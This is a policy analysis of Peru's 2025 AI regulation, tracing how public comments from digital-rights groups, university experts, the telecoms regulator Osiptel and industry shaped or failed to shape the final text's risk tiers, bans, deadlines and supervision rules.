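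Some municipalities (types D to G in the official classification) can choose whether to apply the public-sector duties. One of them could therefore use a high-risk system to decide who receives social support without assessing the system's impact.

By December 2026, the one-year deadlines had passed for the main branches of the state and for companies' use of AI in health, education, justice, security and finance. The deadlines for the Secretariat's ethical guidelines (180 working days) and the national AI strategy (one year) had also passed, but it is unclear whether the government has issued either document.

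### Early assessments of the approved text

Huancapaza (2025), in the Universidad de Lima's journal *Interfases*, compared the new rules with the government's catalogue of 22 AI applications in public bodies, looking for tension between regulatory rhetoric and institutional reality. The catalogue lists each application's name, purpose, technology and responsible body, but not its risk class, so a reader cannot tell from it which of the 22 need an impact assessment. The 2025 regulation does not require public bodies to publish that information either, which makes its strongest duty on the public sector hard to check from outside.

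Congress has been more inclined to punish. Law 32314 brought AI into the criminal law, and a bill by David Jiménez Heredia would restore much of what the Secretariat took out. Under the bill, developers, providers and operators would be liable for damage if they neglected risk management, transparency or human oversight, skipped a required impact assessment, or failed to keep a system traceable and documented. For high-risk systems, courts deciding who has to prove what would consider how much more the company knows than the person it harmed.

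## What did commenters ask for, and what became of their requests?

The Secretariat counted more than 3,000 contributions over the two rounds, but only three detailed submissions appear to be public, all on the May draft. One is from two digital-rights organisations, one from a group of university experts on AI in education, and one from the telecoms regulator. No comments on the November draft appear to be public, although that round was larger.

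When the 2025 regulation matches a request, the request may not have caused the change. Unpublished comments may have asked for the same thing, and both the Secretariat and its critics drew on the EU's AI Act. The bans on crime prediction, sensitive biometric inferences and real-time identification, all new since May, have close counterparts in that Act, although Zavala told Congress that the revised text had moved away from the European model.

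### Access Now and Hiperderecho on rights and risk

Access Now and Hiperderecho sent the longest submission, on 31 May 2024. Their broadest objection was to risk-based regulation itself. In their view, this approach makes human rights negotiable because the state balances them against other values, such as innovation. Such laws also tend to contain exceptions, such as those for national security or migration control, that let dangerous systems into use. The two organisations asked the Secretariat to start from human rights and to treat risk mitigation as a supplement.

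The Secretariat kept the risk classes and added an exception of the kind commenters had warned about. The 2025 regulation of the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros does not apply to AI for national defence and security, provided the use respects principles such as non-discrimination, proportionality and human oversight. The May draft had no such exception.

The objection was hard to act on, though, because the organisations did not say what a rights-based regulation would contain instead of the tiers. Most of their specific requests would keep the tiers and move particular uses into the banned one.

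Commenters also asked for definitions of the medium and low risk levels, which the May draft named but did not define, and for criteria to classify systems that were not on any list. The later text removes both levels. Its catch-all entry for high-risk uses comes close to providing those criteria.

### Who should comply, and by when

The organisations argued that the May draft's definition of an implementer did not distinguish a company running an AI system from a person using one, especially since the draft never defined "personal activities". Some articles also used "provider" and "implementer" interchangeably. The organisations asked for separate definitions of developers, distributors and importers, each with its own duties. The 2025 regulation defines developers, implementers and users, but not distributors or importers, and it still gives developers and implementers mostly the same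 duties.

The 2025 regulation matches commenters' requests much more closely on deadlines. The May draft gave existing systems no time to adapt, and Access Now and Hiperderecho cited Peruvian precedents for phasing in requirements. The transparency law set different dates for different types of public body to put their information online, and the courts piloted electronic case files before gradually extending them. The 2025 regulation similarly staggers its duties. Osterling's *Alerta Legal* (2026) shows one group for the branches of the state, another for regional governments and public universities, and a third for larger municipalities.

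The request for lighter rules for small firms was less successful. The organisations thought the Secretariat had written the draft for large companies, because it assumed that every implementer had senior managers and an operating team. They cited the EU's AI Act, which gives small firms priority access to sandboxes, dedicated advice channels and lower assessment fees. The 2025 regulation gives small firms and microenterprises their own deadlines, but the extra time doesn't reduce what they have to do.

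They also asked for human rights impact assessments before any system goes into use, to identify its particular dangers and provide evidence for putting it in the right risk class. They distrusted the draft's optional "ethical impact" studies, which had no stated aims or scope. The 2025 regulation requires public bodies to assess high-risk systems but leaves assessments voluntary for companies. León Pacheco, also writing for Hiperderecho, lists assessments among the measures for both sectors without mentioning this difference.

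The European article they cited as a model is also limited in scope, covering public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A private bank with a credit-scoring model would therefore need an assessment in the EU but not in Peru.

### Which uses to ban

Access Now and Hiperderecho drafted a replacement for the May draft's article on banned uses. Their version would ban:

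- subliminal techniques that bypass a person's consciousness, whether or not they cause harm;
- exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, intentionally or not;
- calculating a "social credit" record from people's physical, social or personality characteristics;
- automated recognition of human features in public spaces, including faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA and voices, for any purpose.

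They justified the last ban by citing the presumption of innocence and the inhibiting effect on people who know that cameras can identify them. Their explanation mentions real-time recognition, but their proposed wording does not, so the ban would also have covered matching faces in recorded footage. It had no exceptions, even for finding a missing child. The 2025 regulation bans only real-time identification used to categorise people, and has a long list of exceptions for police work, so it meets a small part of this request.

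The organisations also objected to software that supposedly infers political preference, sexual orientation or emotions from people's bodies, because nobody can verify that it works. The later text bans inferring political preference or sexual orientation this way. It classifies inferring emotions at work or in education as high risk, so that remains lawful under conditions.

The organisations directed some of their sharpest criticism at criminal profiling. They asked which data police would use to build profiles, and whether it could include sensitive or false information. They argued that profiling amounts to judging people before any trial. Peruvian law requires a court order to intercept private communications, and they feared that mass data analysis would bypass that safeguard. They also said that monitoring people who have served their sentences conflicts with the constitutional aim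 of reintegrating offenders into society.

The organisations wanted the whole law enforcement entry moved to the banned list, but the 2025 regulation moves only crime prediction there. Most of the other uses in that entry are now on neither list, so they are less regulated than they were in the draft.

### Does a harm condition invite evasion?

The May draft banned manipulation only when considerable harm was likely, and social scoring only when it had a detrimental effect. Access Now and Hiperderecho called conditions like these road maps for avoiding the rules. They gave no example of a company using such a condition to avoid the rules, but one plausibly could.

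A condition that depends on evidence of harm is weak when the technique hides the harm. If a shopping app used hidden cues to make a million customers each spend slightly more than they intended, its owner could argue that nobody suffered considerable harm. The draft also counted harm to the community, so a regulator might answer that the total was large, but someone would first have to discover the overspending. Customers who do not notice the cues will not complain about them, and the May draft gave the Secretariat no explicit power to inspect the app.

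Removing the condition also has drawbacks, which differ between the two bans. Investigators can recognise a subliminal technique from how a system works, without measuring its effects. An unconditional ban would outlaw few legitimate products, though one might be an app that uses hidden cues to help a smoker quit with their consent. The organisations argue that any benefit is irrelevant because bypassing someone's consciousness already violates their freedom of thought. How persuasive this is depends on whether one thinks manipulation is wrong in itself or because of its effects. Consent complicates the argument on either view, and the proposed wording makes no exception for it.

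Social scoring is harder to ban outright because some ordinary businesses also judge trustworthiness from conduct. Online marketplaces rate sellers, and lenders look at how people repaid earlier loans. The May draft's conditions about unrelated contexts and disproportionate treatment were clumsy, but they separated these practices from a landlord judging someone by their behaviour on a bus. The organisations' version would ban a "social credit" record without defining it. Companies could still evade the ban by claiming that their scores were commercial, instead of by relying on the harm condition.

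So the objection seems strong against the manipulation ban and fairly weak against the scoring ban. The 2025 regulation makes nearly the same distinction. Its manipulation ban no longer requires likely harm, but its scoring ban requires a violation of rights, which puts the scoring ban further from what the organisations wanted than the May draft was.

### Courts, registers and definitions

Two of the organisations' requests about the courts were hard to reconcile. They noted that the draft's article on scope did not mention the courts, although its high-risk list did. They argued that the regulation should cover only administrative bodies, because applying it to judges might breach the separation of powers. They said the courts, which were already testing Justo, a robot assistant that drafts orders in limited situations without deciding the merits, would need their own rules. Later, they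 asked for the same regulation to include stronger safeguards for AI that helps judges. The Secretariat granted neither request. Osterling lists the judiciary among the bodies with a compliance deadline, and the high-risk list no longer has an explicit entry for courts.

Their smaller requests had mixed results.

| What Access Now and Hiperderecho asked for | The 2025 regulation |
|---|---|
| Human oversight as the rule for high-risk systems, instead of only when circumstances warrant it | Goes further: a general principle of human oversight for all AI systems |
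| An explicit statement that private companies must comply | Names private-sector organisations in its scope |
| A free, machine-readable register of public-sector AI, with details of training data and security | No register, and no quarterly list of systems |
| A clear account of how the Secretariat will supervise | Powers to request information, issue alerts and refer cases |
| A link between the right to an explanation and legal liability for damage | No article on implementers' liability |
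| A definition of generative AI that does not confuse it with deepfakes | No definition of generative AI |
| One definition, either of AI or of an AI system | Definitions of both |
| Fewer and more precise references to ethics | Ethics still appears in its aims and principles |

The register is probably the most significant loss. The organisations had welcomed the quarterly list as a good start and wanted researchers to be able to analyse it by computer, but the later text removed the list entirely.

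### University experts on AI in education

MetaRed's *Pronunciamiento de la Comunidad de Expertos en Inteligencia Artificial para la Educación* supports the May draft. MetaRed is a network of universities that work together on technology. Its Peruvian group on AI in education had 447 participants from several countries, who had met online every Friday since January 2023. Sixteen of them signed the statement.

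Nearly all their requests concerned the chapter on promoting AI. They wanted the Ministry of Education to write a basic guide to AI skills for pupils from first grade to the end of secondary school, and to create courses that certify teachers. They also made proposals for adults returning to study, parents and older people, because fear and unfamiliarity might keep these groups away from the technology. Zavala later told Congress that the revised text provided for AI courses in the national curriculum, and the 2025 regulation includes a principle on AI education at every stage of life. Both broadly match these requests, though Zavala did not mention a guide or teacher certificates.

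MetaRed's most pointed criticism was about research. The May draft would have judged the success of publicly supported AI research by the number of papers in indexed journals. MetaRed proposed judging it by solutions to regional needs, and asked for regional innovation laboratories and more applied work in mining, agribusiness and tourism. The proposal is sensible, since a university can publish more papers without helping local farmers or miners. But solutions are harder to count than papers, and MetaRed did not suggest how to measure them.

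Roberto Sepúlveda, a member from a technological university in Havana, thought the definition of training data was redundant and doubted that people everywhere would understand "automation bias" in the same way. The definitions in the 2025 regulation include neither term, which is consistent with the first comment but doesn't address the second.

The statement does not cover the high-risk entry for education, the part of the draft that would have affected universities most. The later text limits that entry to children and adolescents, which is a considerable relief for universities, though their own experts had not publicly asked for it.

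### Osiptel, the telecoms regulator

The telecoms regulator, Osiptel, raised a legal problem that the other commenters did not. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez, who drafted its report, argued that a regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements. They said that restrictions on rights, such as the May draft's bans, must already be in that law, which contains none. They also cited the principle that nobody may stop a private party from doing what the law does not prohibit.

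The Secretariat doubled the number of bans without a change to the law. Its best defence is that the bans give effect to the statute's commitment to human rights and to rights that the Constitution already protects. That defence is stronger for the ban on mass surveillance without a legal basis than for a ban on a technique that no statute mentions. A company accused of a prohibited use could still raise Osiptel's argument in court.

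Osiptel also doubted whether all ten duties for high-risk systems could apply to private firms such as telecoms operators, which already used chatbots, automated call centres and remote network monitoring. In line with this concern, the 2025 regulation drops most of those duties and puts companies and public bodies in separate chapters.

Several technical requests fared well:

- Osiptel wanted another name for the implementer, because the word suggests someone who integrates AI into a product or process. The Secretariat kept the name and changed the definition to that meaning.
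- It wanted one set of national guidelines instead of separate ones for each public body. The later text gives the Secretariat the task of approving guidelines and standards, along with the power to issue binding opinions.
- It worried that sharing public bodies' computing capacity would disrupt their own projects, since each body buys what it needs. The May draft's principle of shared access is not among the principles in the 2025 regulation.

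Osiptel also asked for open-ended risk lists, arguing that technology changes too fast for closed ones. The May draft already let the Secretariat extend the lists by resolution, a power that Osiptel's report does not discuss. The later text replaces that power with the catch-all, so the high-risk class can still grow case by case but the list of bans cannot.

Osiptel also asked where the money for training public servants would come from, and suggested using ministries' unspent budgets. The approving decree instead requires public bodies to pay for everything from their existing budgets, without additional money from the Treasury.

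Osiptel wrote little about overlap with its own powers. It said it would prioritise supervising biometric identification within its functions, but did not ask for a rule on which authority should lead when a telecoms company misuses such a system. According to Osterling's *Nuevo marco legal para la IA en el Perú* (2025), the approved text provides for shared supervision, with the prime minister's department coordinating with Osiptel, the data protection authority, the consumer protection agency and others. This gives Osiptel a recognised role, but a company could still face several authorities over one incident.

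### Companies and trade associations

The Secretariat says companies took part in the consultations, but hardly anything they submitted is public. No comments on either draft appear to be available from the Latin American Internet Association (ALAI), AmCham Perú, the foreign trade association ComexPerú, the Lima Chamber of Commerce, the banking association Asbanc or any large technology firm. It is therefore unclear, for example, whether banks asked for the fraud-detection exception. They had an obvious interest in it, but the Secretariat could have taken it from the EU's AI Act.

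The associations' public letters from 2024 concern bills in Congress. ALAI's *Comentarios al Proyecto de Ley No. 7033/2023-CR* (2024) and ComexPerú's *Carta N° 68-2024/DE/COMEXPERU* (2024) both predate the May draft and address a bill to regulate the development and use of AI. ComexPerú's *Carta N° 193-2024/DE/COMEXPERU* (2024), from August, addresses another bill.

The closest thing to an industry view of the drafts comes from the hearing where Zavala spoke (Congreso de la República, *Comisión de Ciencia, Innovación y Tecnología, 16.ª Sesión Ordinaria*, 2025). No trade association spoke, but Bruno Fernández de Córdova and Sofía Fernández, representing the technology regulation consultancy Niubox, presented a study of 109 AI bills in Latin America. About 18% of the bills drew on the EU's AI Act, and only about 10% aimed to encourage investment or train workers. Sofía Fernández questioned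 whether rules from elsewhere suited the region.

Niubox asked legislators to study local companies before regulating them, consult everyone affected, and make sure small businesses had access to AI. Fernández de Córdova also urged Congress to support the regulation once it was approved and to avoid new changes that would delay it. Neither speaker asked for a change to a particular article, although the second consultation had closed less than five months earlier.

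The transcript also contains the Secretariat's only known public explanation of how comments changed the text. When the chair asked what had changed since the first draft, Zavala answered that the first draft had applied only to the public sector and had resembled the EU's AI Act too closely, with four risk levels and no assessment of Peruvian conditions. Zavala said that after international organisations and citizens commented, the Secretariat extended the rules to private organisations and tried to promote innovation.

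That account is partly wrong, because the May draft's article on scope already included the private sector "where applicable". Access Now, Hiperderecho and Osiptel all understood it that way. The comments therefore cannot have introduced the private sector's coverage, though they may have led the Secretariat to make it clearer.

Industry's later statements are more favourable to the approved text. Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues (2025), in *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam*, a report for Niubox, criticise a regional habit of regulating out of "technopanic" and credit Peru's regulation with first steps towards balancing risk and innovation. In *Comentarios al pre-dictamen recaído en los proyectos de ley* (2026), ALAI told Congress that Peru had no shortage of AI regulation and should shelve a proposal on labelling, traceability and copyright. ALAI said the Secretariat, ComexPerú,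 the Lima Chamber of Commerce and Niubox shared that view. A business group opposing a stricter bill has good reason to praise the rules already in force, so the letter is weak evidence of what ALAI thought of the drafts in 2024.

### Agreement and conflict between the groups

The digital-rights organisations and Osiptel agreed most clearly about the implementer. Both thought the definition confused users with the businesses that put AI systems into operation, and both pointed out that some of the duties, such as having a multidisciplinary team, made no sense for an individual. They also wanted the public to have more information about AI systems. Osiptel proposed that the Secretariat collect and publish the transparency information that implementers had to provide. This would have complemented the register that the digital-rights organisations requested, but the later text contains neither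 measure.

The three submissions made different requests about ethics. MetaRed called for ethical use of AI in education, with informed consent and protection of students' data. Osiptel asked for a definition of ethics. Access Now and Hiperderecho wanted the Secretariat to use the term less, because more than 170 sets of AI ethics principles already existed and none could replace enforceable rights.

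The sharpest conflict was over private companies. The digital-rights organisations wanted companies to have the same basic duties as the state, with allowances for size, arguing that a harmful system does the same damage whoever runs it. Osiptel feared that this would hold back private development. On the bans, the digital-rights organisations asked for a longer list with fewer conditions, while Osiptel doubted that the Secretariat could ban anything the law had not banned. Congress could satisfy both by writing the bans into Law 31814, which would remove Osiptel's legal objection and give the bans a firmer basis than a decree.
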